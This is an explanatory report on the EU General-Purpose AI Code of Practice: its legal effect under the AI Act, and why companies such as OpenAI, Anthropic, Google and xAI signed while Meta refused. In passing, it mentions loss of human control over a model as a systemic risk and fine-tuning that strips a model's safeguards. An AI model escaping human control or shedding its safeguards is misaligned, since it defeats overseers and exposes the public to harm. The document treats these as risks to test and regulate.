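# Who signed the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, and why

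## What the Code is and what signing it changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that describes how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's rules for such models began to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and others signed the whole Code, xAI signed one of the Code's three chapters, and Meta refused to sign.

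The AI Act binds every company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it signs the Code. Signing changes how the company shows that it complies and how the Commission checks.

### The duties and the chapters

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 53 gives every provider four duties. It must keep technical documentation of the model, including how the model was trained and tested, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must give usable information to downstream companies that build the model into their own systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content used for training.

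Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. According to the European Commission's guidance, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), though a provider may contest the presumption and the Commission may designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must test them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

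The chapters of the Code follow this division closely, with one duty left to a separate document.

| Duty | Who bears it | Where a provider finds the method |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for downstream companies, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | All providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk | Transparency chapter |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | All providers | Copyright chapter |
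| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | All providers | Separate template from the AI Office |
| Testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, Article 55(1) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter |

The Code mostly adds precision to the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets deadlines, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025). A provider that signs the chapter accepts these deadlines, while one that does not must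 still report without undue delay and defend its own interpretation of that phrase.

Few companies need the *Safety & Security Chapter*. In a statement published with it on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs said they drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

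### Drafting, approval and dates

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The Commission released their drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The press release for the final text, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), mentions over 1,000 stakeholders, among them model providers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The Commission's questions and answers on the final Code put the figure above 1,400. Article 56 of the Act required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025. The final Code was published almost ten weeks after that date, 23 days before providers' duties began.

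Providers could rely on the Code only after an adequacy assessment found that following it is an acceptable way to show compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both made that finding on 1 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that the Commission concluded the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. The Commission noted that the text has no formal performance indicators but judged the reporting commitments sufficient for now, and it can reassess the Code later. If the finding had been negative, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to write common rules for all providers by implementing act.

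An adequacy finding does not make the Code compulsory. The 2025 version of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, provided for a stronger instrument, an implementing act that would give a code "general validity" throughout the Union. The amended Article 56, in force since July 2026, no longer provides for one. It also makes the Commission alone responsible for the assessment, though the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

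Three dates govern the rest:

- From 2 August 2025, the duties apply to providers that place new models on the market.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must bring models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 into line.

The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but not the start of enforcement against model providers, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication, notes. For the first year, then, providers had legal duties that the AI Office had no power to enforce. The chairs' statement of July 2025 gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market, and all three have until 2027 to comply under the long transition for older models.

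### What a signature does

A company signs the Code by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. The AI Office then lists the company publicly if the company agrees. The European Commission (2025) set no deadline in its questions and answers on signing, but it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025.

From then on, the Commission concentrates its enforcement on whether the signatory adheres to the Code. An official assessing whether a signatory complies with Article 55 can check the company's conduct against a text that both sides have accepted. Without a code, the official would first have to decide what adequate risk assessment looks like for that company's models. The Commission adds that signatories benefit from "increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take.

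How much legal protection this gives is less clear. Paul, Weiss raised the possibility of a safe harbour, because the AI Office would treat signatories who comply with the Code as complying with the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* says the Code does not provide legal certainty, since adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The wording of the Act supports Crowell & Moring's reading. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) is available. Only the standard brings a "presumption of conformity". Still, the Commission enforces these rules, so its public statement of how it will treat signatories matters a good deal in practice, even if it would not bind a court.

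The Commission also promised leniency in the first year, but its two statements of that promise differ slightly. In its questions and answers on the final Code, it said that during the year from 2 August 2025 it would not consider signatories who had yet to implement everything to have broken their commitments, and would not "reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its questions and answers on signing, it said only that the AI Office "will not necessarily" find a breach. In both, it promised to treat such companies as acting in good faith and to work with them. The promise probably mattered less than it appeared, because the Commission could not fine anyone during that year. The Commission says it will enforce full compliance from August 2026.

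A signatory may withdraw at any time. A signature does not carry over to later versions of the Code. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, and the Commission will send signatories any updated text and invite them to sign again.

A provider can also sign only some chapters, in which case it gets the benefit of the Code only for the duties those chapters cover. This was not obvious in July 2025, because Article 56(7) provides that companies whose models carry no systemic risk may limit their adherence to the Article 53 duties, which could imply that companies with systemic-risk models must sign the whole Code. Gustavo Gil Gasiola, in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), thought it unclear whether the Commission would allow selective adherence. He saw a risk of fragmentation if it did and of fewer signatures if it did not. The Commission did allow it.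 Its list of signatories, on the page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, shows that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means".

### What a provider must do without one

That phrase comes from the Act, which requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This duty falls on any non-signatory, which must persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate.

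According to the Commission's questions and answers on signing, non-signatories "will have to" report their measures to the AI Office. They are "expected to" explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. Throughout a model's life, they "may" also receive more requests for information and for access to the model for evaluation. The Commission's reason is that it will know less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail, including about later changes to a model.

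A gap analysis is only an example of an acceptable explanation, so a company could in principle justify its measures without mentioning the Code. That would be awkward, because the Commission has already found the Code's measures adequate, and an official reviewing different ones will want to know how and why they differ. To that extent, even companies that rejected the Code will have their measures compared with it.

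More requests bring some legal risk, because an incorrect or incomplete answer to a formal request can lead to a fine. The requests themselves are not a penalty, and the Commission can send them to signatories too.

### How commitments bear on fines

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested, or denied access to a model for evaluation.

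Neither refusing to sign the Code nor breaking it is on that list. A signatory that neglects a commitment can be fined only if its conduct also fits one of the four grounds, though the neglect weakens its evidence that it complies with the Act.

Commitments matter later, when the Commission sets the amount of a fine. Article 101 requires it to take into account commitments that the provider made in a code of practice, without specifying whether they should raise or lower the fine. The most likely reading is that a company that made serious commitments and kept most of them can ask for a lower fine. But nothing in the wording prevents the Commission from imposing a higher fine because a company ignored a commitment it had made publicly. A non-signatory has no code commitments for the Commission to consider, but any commitments it makes during the Commission's own proceedings also count.

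### The copyright duty by either route

A provider that trains its model on text from the web is subject to EU copyright law, which permits text and data mining of works to which a company has lawful access, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. Article 53(1)(c) therefore requires the provider to have a policy to comply with copyright law and, in particular, to identify and respect such reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". These obligations apply whether or not the provider signs the Code.

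According to Paul, Weiss, a provider that signs the Copyright chapter agrees to write a copyright policy, adopt safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected works, and name a contact point for rightsholders' complaints. Its crawlers must obey robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website, and other appropriate machine-readable signals. The provider must not circumvent paywalls or similar technical barriers, and it must exclude websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The AI Office then checks whether the provider has done these things.

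If the same provider does not sign, it may still adopt all of those measures, and its gap analysis will then be short. If it instead obeys robots.txt and disregards all other signals, it has broken no commitment, but it must convince the Commission that robots.txt alone satisfies the Act's reference to state-of-the-art technologies. It might succeed. A signatory that did the same would fall short of a specific measure in the Code, and the AI Office would raise this with it as a question of adherence. Signatories also face some uncertainty because, as Paul, Weiss observes, the industry still lacks clarity on how anyone will determine which other protocols count.

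A publisher that believes a model's developer copied its work unlawfully can sue whether or not the developer signed the Code. According to CADE, the Commission stressed in its adequacy opinion that taking part in the Code does not replace a company's wider obligations under EU law, especially copyright.

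## The companies that signed, and the reasons they gave

The French developer Mistral was the first leading company to commit to the Code. About a week earlier, it had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay of the AI Act. Google signed near the end of July while objecting to parts of the Code and the Act. Some signatories seem to have published no reasons for signing.

### Objections before July

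Google and Meta both criticised the Code in February 2025, when it was still a draft. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, called it a "step in the wrong direction", according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. Deccan Herald's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* reports that an Alphabet executive also told Politico that month that the provisions on copyright and on third-party testing of models went too far.

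In April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter arguing against adopting the Code as then drafted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). In May, an EU official told Euronews (2025) that American companies were still "very proactive" and that their attitude to the Code had not changed under the new administration. The official had an interest in saying so, but most of the large American developers later signed.

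On 3 July, the heads of dozens of European companies and associations asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. The heise online article *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gives their number as 46. The version of the letter posted by the EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, has 58 names, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and wanted the delay to cover general-purpose AI models as well as high-risk AI systems. They objected in particular that the duties for general-purpose models would begin in August and the Commission had still not released the Code.

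Some governments had asked for a delay too. Poland raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Heise online reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology policy, would consider postponement only if the Code was not ready in time. The Commission published the Code a week after the letter and kept to its timetable.

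On the day the code was published, CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, said in *AI Act* (2025) that the final text still placed a "disproportionate" burden on AI providers.

### Mistral and OpenAI

Mistral had committed to the code by 11 July, when OpenAI became the second leading AI company to do so, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral appears to have published no reasons, so its motives can only be inferred.

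Its two positions are compatible, because a company can think a law premature and still take the most convenient route to complying with it. The letter was about when the law should start to apply. By 10 July the Commission was keeping to its dates, and the Code, whose absence the letter's signers had complained about, was available.

Most of the letter's other signers never faced that choice, because they ran companies that mainly use AI models or sell products built on them. Mistral was the only company on the European Commission's first list of signatories whose head had signed the letter. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, joined the Code later and was on the Commission's list by April 2026. Its co-founder Robin Rombach had also signed the letter.

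OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign the Code "subject to the current version being formally approved by the AI Board". This wording let OpenAI reconsider if the Board rejected the Code or if the text changed before approval. The Board approved the Code unchanged on 1 August, and OpenAI was on the list of signatories that the Commission released that day.

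OpenAI said it had always developed models with transparency, accountability and safety "at the forefront", and that signing would reinforce measures it already took. It pointed to its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deploying its most advanced models safely, first published in 2023 and updated in April 2025. It also mentioned its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, its limits and the risks it was tested for.

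Much of the announcement, however, was about business and infrastructure. OpenAI used it to launch the European part of "OpenAI for Countries", a programme of partnerships with governments. The company had submitted expressions of interest in joining consortiums for the EU's AI gigafactories, large publicly backed computing centres. It was working with Estonia to bring a version of ChatGPT to secondary schools, wanted new partnerships with public authorities, and offered to help raise national funds for AI start-ups. It said EU member states were among its top markets for subscribers, software developers and business customers.

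OpenAI called the Code a "springboard" for this campaign. It also complained that regulation had too often received the most attention in Europe, and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses. It announced the signature and the sales programme together, which is some evidence of a commercial motive, though it never wrote that it was signing to win customers or government contracts.

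### Microsoft, Anthropic and Google

On 17 July the AI Office invited providers to sign and said it would publish the list of signatories on 1 August. The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents" (Reuters, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025). He said Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement. Meta announced the same day that it would not sign.

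Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its reasons were the most closely tied of any company's to what the Code requires. Anthropic argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and that the Code makes this a baseline. Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risks. Anthropic said these frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules under which it tightens safeguards as its models become more capable. It singled out the assessment of catastrophic risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

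Anthropic also asked for flexibility, so that the rules could change as testing methods improve, but it did not object to any particular measure in the Code. It cited its own policy, which it had revised several times in nearly two years. The latest revision clarified which attackers one of the policy's security standards was meant to cover, after the company had come to understand the threats better. Anthropic added that the industry was still working out how to assess the systemic risks that the Code identifies, and that different risks need different methods. It wanted bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry organisation, to keep developing common practices.

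Google's announcement on 30 July, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, was shorter and more critical. Walker's one positive reason for signing was his hope that the Code, "as applied", would promote Europeans' access to secure, first-rate AI tools. He then warned that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could "chill" model development and deployment in Europe.

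Walker did not say which measures he meant. He also wrote of "the AI Act and Code" together, so it is hard to tell how much of the complaint concerned the voluntary Code and how much the binding Act. Google may have chosen the words "as applied" because much would depend on how the AI Office interpreted the text. It promised to work with the Office to keep the Code "proportionate".

Microsoft confirmed on 31 July that it would sign. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CIO Dive (2025), Nanna-Louise Linde, its vice-president for European government affairs, said the company was signing to build trust in its models, support the European AI ecosystem, and demonstrate its "long-standing compliance with EU law". She added that the AI Act was complex and "would benefit from simplification". xAI announced its partial signature around the same time.

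It is unclear whether the final text gave these companies anything that the March draft had not. Google said the final text came closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals "than where it began", but gave no examples. In February an Alphabet executive had objected to the provisions on copyright and third-party testing. In July Walker still objected on copyright but did not mention third-party testing, although "steps that slow approvals" could include it. That omission is thin evidence that the drafters had met Google's concerns.

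The clearest easing was that companies could opt out of individual chapters when they signed. The Commission had clarified this by 18 July, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Among the large developers, only xAI used this option, so it does not explain why the others signed the whole Code.

### The list of 1 August

The Commission named 26 companies as the first signatories, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). That number excludes xAI, which a copy of the Commission's page from 4 August mentions separately from the 26 signatories of the whole Code. Including xAI, 27 companies signed at least one chapter. The page gives only names, so the grouping below is approximate.

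| Kind of company | Signatories of the whole Code |
|---|---|
| Large US technology companies and AI developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow |
| Other developers based outside the EU | Bria AI, Cohere, Writer |
| European companies with known models | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Mistral AI, Pleias |
| Small firms with little or no known general-purpose model | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Dweve, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Open Hippo, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |

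Amazon and IBM signed the whole Code, but neither seems to have publicly explained why.

The small firms' reasons for signing are less clear. A firm with no general-purpose AI model on the market gives up almost nothing by signing, and it appears on the European Commission's official list next to Google and Microsoft. Some of them may have signed for that reason, though there is no direct evidence of it. Eight of the ten were no longer on the list by September 2026.

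Because of these firms, the 26 signatures are a poor measure of support for the Code. It matters more which developers of the most advanced models signed. Meta was the only leading American or European one to refuse outright. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, signed.

### The American complaint

On the day of Google's announcement, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the EU of coercion. An interviewer at CSIS, a Washington think tank, had pointed out that some American companies had already agreed to follow the Code. Kratsios replied that the Europeans had these companies "over the barrel of a gun". The companies wanted access to the EU because it is a big market, and they could either sign or face the AI Act itself, which he described as more stringent and still poorly defined. He called the tactics "very unfortunate"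 (CSIS transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025).

A former EU policymaker strongly rebutted this assessment, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*.

Kratsios was wrong to present the Act as the alternative to the Code, because the Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and Meta could refuse to sign and still offer its models in the EU. His complaint is stronger as a description of bargaining power. Companies that wanted European customers could not avoid the law, and the Commission had told them that they could expect more requests for information if they didn't sign. This put pressure on them to sign, but they still had a real choice, as the different decisions of Meta and xAI show.

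The wish to sell in Europe is therefore a good explanation of why these companies accepted EU regulation, but a weaker one of why they chose the Code over another way of complying. OpenAI is a partial exception because it also wanted partnerships with European governments, and signing publicly could plausibly help it get them.

### Legal certainty and existing safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not mention fines or lighter supervision in their announcements, but observers have assumed that these mattered. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office made a similar case to the companies in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which offered signatories "greater predictability".

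The best evidence that companies cared about legal certainty is that OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board's approval, the step that would let providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. If OpenAI had wanted only to show its commitment to safety, it could have signed regardless of what the AI Board decided. Smith's welcome for direct contact with the AI Office is weaker evidence of the same concern. But Meta turned down the same benefits, so legal certainty cannot have decided the matter for every company.

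Another likely reason is that several signatories already had policies resembling what the Safety and Security chapter asks for, so signing required less new work. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to saying this when they cited the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework, respectively. In a report published on an OECD website, Amazon describes testing its Nova Premier model for critical risks under its own Frontier Model Safety Framework. Amazon was therefore already doing some of the necessary work, but it is only an inference that this was why it signed.

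Signing the Code still added obligations for a company that already had such a policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Week in AI Governance*, argued that the safety chapter considerably strengthened the companies' commitments and added a way to enforce them, and that even Anthropic would have to do more than before. The main difference is that Anthropic could revise its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever it judged that experience required it, but as a signatory it also has to satisfy the AI Office that its framework meets the Code.

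## Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta already had its own safety policy when it decided whether to sign the Code. The latest version of its Frontier AI Framework was dated 14 July 2025, according to *Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Four days later, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign.

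### Kaplan's statement

"Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan wrote in a post quoted at length in TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. He said Meta had carefully reviewed the Code. He argued that it creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", though he did not name any of them. He also said it will "throttle" the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe and "stunt" European companies that want to build on them.

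The claim about legal uncertainty has some basis. Much of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". Signatories must often use "state of the art" methods, which the glossary defines as going "beyond best practice", so the standard will change as research advances. Even a company that follows the whole chapter has no conclusive evidence that it complies with the Act.

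But refusing to sign does not remove the uncertainty, because much of it comes from the Act. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. The Code narrows that category somewhat by listing four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company outside the Code must work out for itself which risks the AI Office will expect it to cover.

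Kaplan's prediction about European business is harder to test. He gave no figures and did not say which products Meta would delay or withhold. He cited as support the "Stop the Clock" letter, which he said 44 of Europe's largest businesses had signed. The letter came out a week before the final Code, so it shows discontent with the Act but not with the text Meta rejected.

Meta also refused without waiting for more clarity. Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that it did so on the same day the Commission published further guidance on the rules. The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code two weeks later.

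### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Companies had complained since the early drafts about external evaluation, in which outsiders test models. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* described such testing as a new feature of the first draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to giving outside evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to models.

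Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on activemind.legal, requires models with systemic risk to be tested but does not specify who must test them. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which seems to leave the choice open.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter removes most of that choice by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model whose risks it has good grounds to consider acceptable. It is also exempt if it looks early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

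The obligations continue after release. Unless the model qualifies for the first exception, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, and to a matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Nothing in Article 55 is this specific, and these commitments add to a signatory's existing obligations rather than just clarifying them.

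The final text moved closer to the industry paper on some points. It requires "adequate" access for evaluators, who must have security protocols and agree to protect confidential information. The paper had also objected to reporting every six months on whether a company's safety framework was adequate and followed. The final Code requires that assessment every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer working.

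The copyright measures stay closer to the law. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to respect rightsholders' reservations against text and data mining. Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter, published by the European Commission, sets out how a crawler should meet this existing duty. The crawler must obey robots.txt and other machine-readable protocols that either have been adopted by standards bodies or are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed.

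The Code requires less than copyright law in one respect. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* pointed out that the March draft required only "best efforts" to follow protocols other than robots.txt, whereas the legal duty to respect rights reservations is absolute. The final text dropped "best efforts", but the commitment still covers only recognised protocols. Rightsholders may reserve their rights in any appropriate manner, so a signatory could follow the measure and still infringe copyright.

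Other copyright measures do add duties that Article 53 does not mention. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers, let rightsholders receive automatic notice of changes, and accept complaints from rightsholders and deal with them within a reasonable time. Mondaq's *EU's AI Code of Practice* concludes that the Code tightens the Act's requirement by adding the complaints procedure and making companies decide who is responsible internally. These are fairly modest administrative duties. Complaints must concern the company's commitments under the chapter, and the company may disregard those that are manifestly unfounded.

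Kaplan was therefore right that parts of the Code go beyond the wording of the Act. His phrase "far beyond" is defensible for the rules on external evaluation, but it describes the copyright measures poorly.

The Code is voluntary. The chairs appointed by the European Commission described the safety chapter as "a way of complying" with the Act, and the chapter itself states that a provider may achieve equal or better safety by other means. Meta never promised to use external evaluators, so it would not break a commitment by not using them.

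Critics can argue, however, that a voluntary benchmark becomes hard to avoid once the regulator has approved it. Perkins Coie's *Delayed EU Code of Practice Provides Compliance Framework for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that the Code might become a "de facto compliance standard", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) soon used the Code as a benchmark, comparing its rules on evaluators with the practices of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies that had not signed.

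The Code puts pressure on Meta but does not create a legal duty for it. If Meta tests a model only internally, the AI Office can ask why that is adequate when the approved Code requires outside testers. Meta can answer that the Act's preamble treats internal testing as an option. It would then have to show that its tests were good enough, as it would have had to do without a Code.

### The Commission's response to Meta

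EU sources said in July that signing was voluntary, but that companies that declined would have to show other ways of meeting their obligations, according to TechInformed.

Meta also risked closer scrutiny. Kroet wrote that companies outside the Code "will face more inspections", while the Commission's guidance said only that they "may" receive more requests.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that develops the Grok models, announced its decision on X on 31 July, the day before the Commission published its list. It said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions a clear "over-reach". The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that the company did not respond when asked, outside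 business hours, whether it would sign the other two chapters. It had not done so by September 2026.

xAI's choice is surprising because the safety and security chapter it signed adds the most to the Act, including external evaluations, while the copyright chapter it rejected mostly restates existing law. xAI may have objected more to the underlying copyright rules than to the Code's version of them. Its statement partly supports this, because xAI criticised the Act and the Code together. Declining the chapter does not release xAI from the Act.

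xAI must therefore satisfy the AI Office separately on three duties in Article 53, whose text is on the European Commission's website: technical documentation, information for companies that build on its models, and a copyright policy.

Opting out of the Transparency chapter saves xAI little work, because it must supply the information the Act requires with or without the chapter's standard form. Opting out of the Copyright chapter makes more difference. xAI has not promised to handle complaints under the Code or to publish details of its crawlers, but it must provide its own evidence that its copyright policy works, whereas a signatory could point to an approved set of measures.

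xAI has the same safety commitments as OpenAI or Google. It must give the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each new model with systemic risk before placing it on the market. The Future of Life Institute lists an xAI Risk Management Framework dated 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement. xAI may have been preparing for the Code, but the timing does not prove this.

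### Why Meta did not do the same

Meta could have signed one chapter too. The Commission had made clear by 18 July that companies could opt out of individual chapters, and the Code has remained open for signature. Meta could have left out the copyright chapter if it objected mainly to copyright measures, or the safety chapter if it objected mainly to external evaluation. Kaplan did not explain why no chapter was acceptable. Google voiced similar complaints about the Act and the Code but signed all three chapters.

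Three explanations are worth considering, but in each case only the background is documented, and the link to Meta's decision is inferred.

Meta has let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, the trained parameters that let others run and modify a model. This could make the Code's safety chapter unusually awkward for Meta. The chapter requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its restrictions. Signatories may also have to withdraw or recall a model whose risks prove unacceptable, and Meta cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

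Other provisions are easier to meet with open models. The duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends once the company publishes them, and a public download can count as giving evaluators access. Mistral, which also releases many of its models' weights, signed the whole Code, although it may have had less reason to object to the safety chapter if its models fell below the threshold for systemic risk. Open release also would not explain why Meta rejected the Transparency chapter.

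Copyright litigation is a weak explanation for why Meta refused the whole Code. American authors have sued Meta for using their books to train Llama, and the company might not want to make public promises about copyright that claimants could quote against it. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic also faced copyright suits, and they signed. Meta could also have avoided such promises by declining the copyright chapter, as xAI did.

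InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU's AI Code of Practice* cites Will Shanklin of Engadget, who observed that Meta had clashed with EU regulators before. Meta had also stayed out of the AI Pact, a voluntary EU scheme that around 100 companies joined in September 2024. The European Audiovisual Observatory described Meta, Apple and X, Musk's social network, as sceptical of the new AI laws. Meta gave a milder explanation. A spokesperson said the company might join the pact later and was concentrating on preparing to comply with the Act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Apple and Meta Decline to Join EU 'AI Act Compliance Pact'*.

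Meta does not reject every voluntary EU instrument, since in 2026 it signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content (European Commission, 2026). Mistral, like Meta, had stayed out of the AI Pact, but it was the first leading developer to commit to the Code.

Of the three explanations, a wider dispute with the EU best fits Kaplan's statement. He began with Europe's general direction on AI, cited a campaign to delay the Act, and identified no measure whose removal would have changed Meta's mind. This suggests opposition to the EU's approach more than a judgment on each of the three chapters. But this interpretation rests on one short post, and Meta may have had detailed legal objections that it chose not to publish.

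### Developers that are simply absent

Meta publicly refused to sign. Several other important developers are missing from the European Commission's list of signatories, and none of them seems to have announced a decision or given a public reason. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, as TechInformed noted, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Z.ai were still missing from the list in September 2026. So was Apple, which builds its own models into its devices.

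In August 2025, a company's absence from the list of signatories was weak evidence that it had not signed, because the Commission warned that some signatures might take time to appear. After more than a year, delay is an unlikely explanation. The companies still missing may have preferred to show compliance in another way, thought the Act did not apply to their models, or seen too little benefit in signing.

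The Chinese developers may also have had more work to do to comply. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. If these three companies' models carry systemic risk, signing the safety chapter would have required each company to write a framework and submit it to the AI Office. That might have discouraged them from signing, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

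## What the split has meant for the Code's authority, August 2025 to December 2026

In 2025, commentators disagreed about how much it mattered that Meta had refused to sign the Code and xAI had signed only part of it. Gry Hasselbalch, a Danish scholar of data ethics, regarded signing as a formality, because the AI Act binds every provider anyway. The law firm Perkins Coie warned that the Code could become the standard in practice even for companies that had not signed. The Commission encouraged that view by calling the Code the benchmark for showing compliance, as MLex reported on the day Meta refused.

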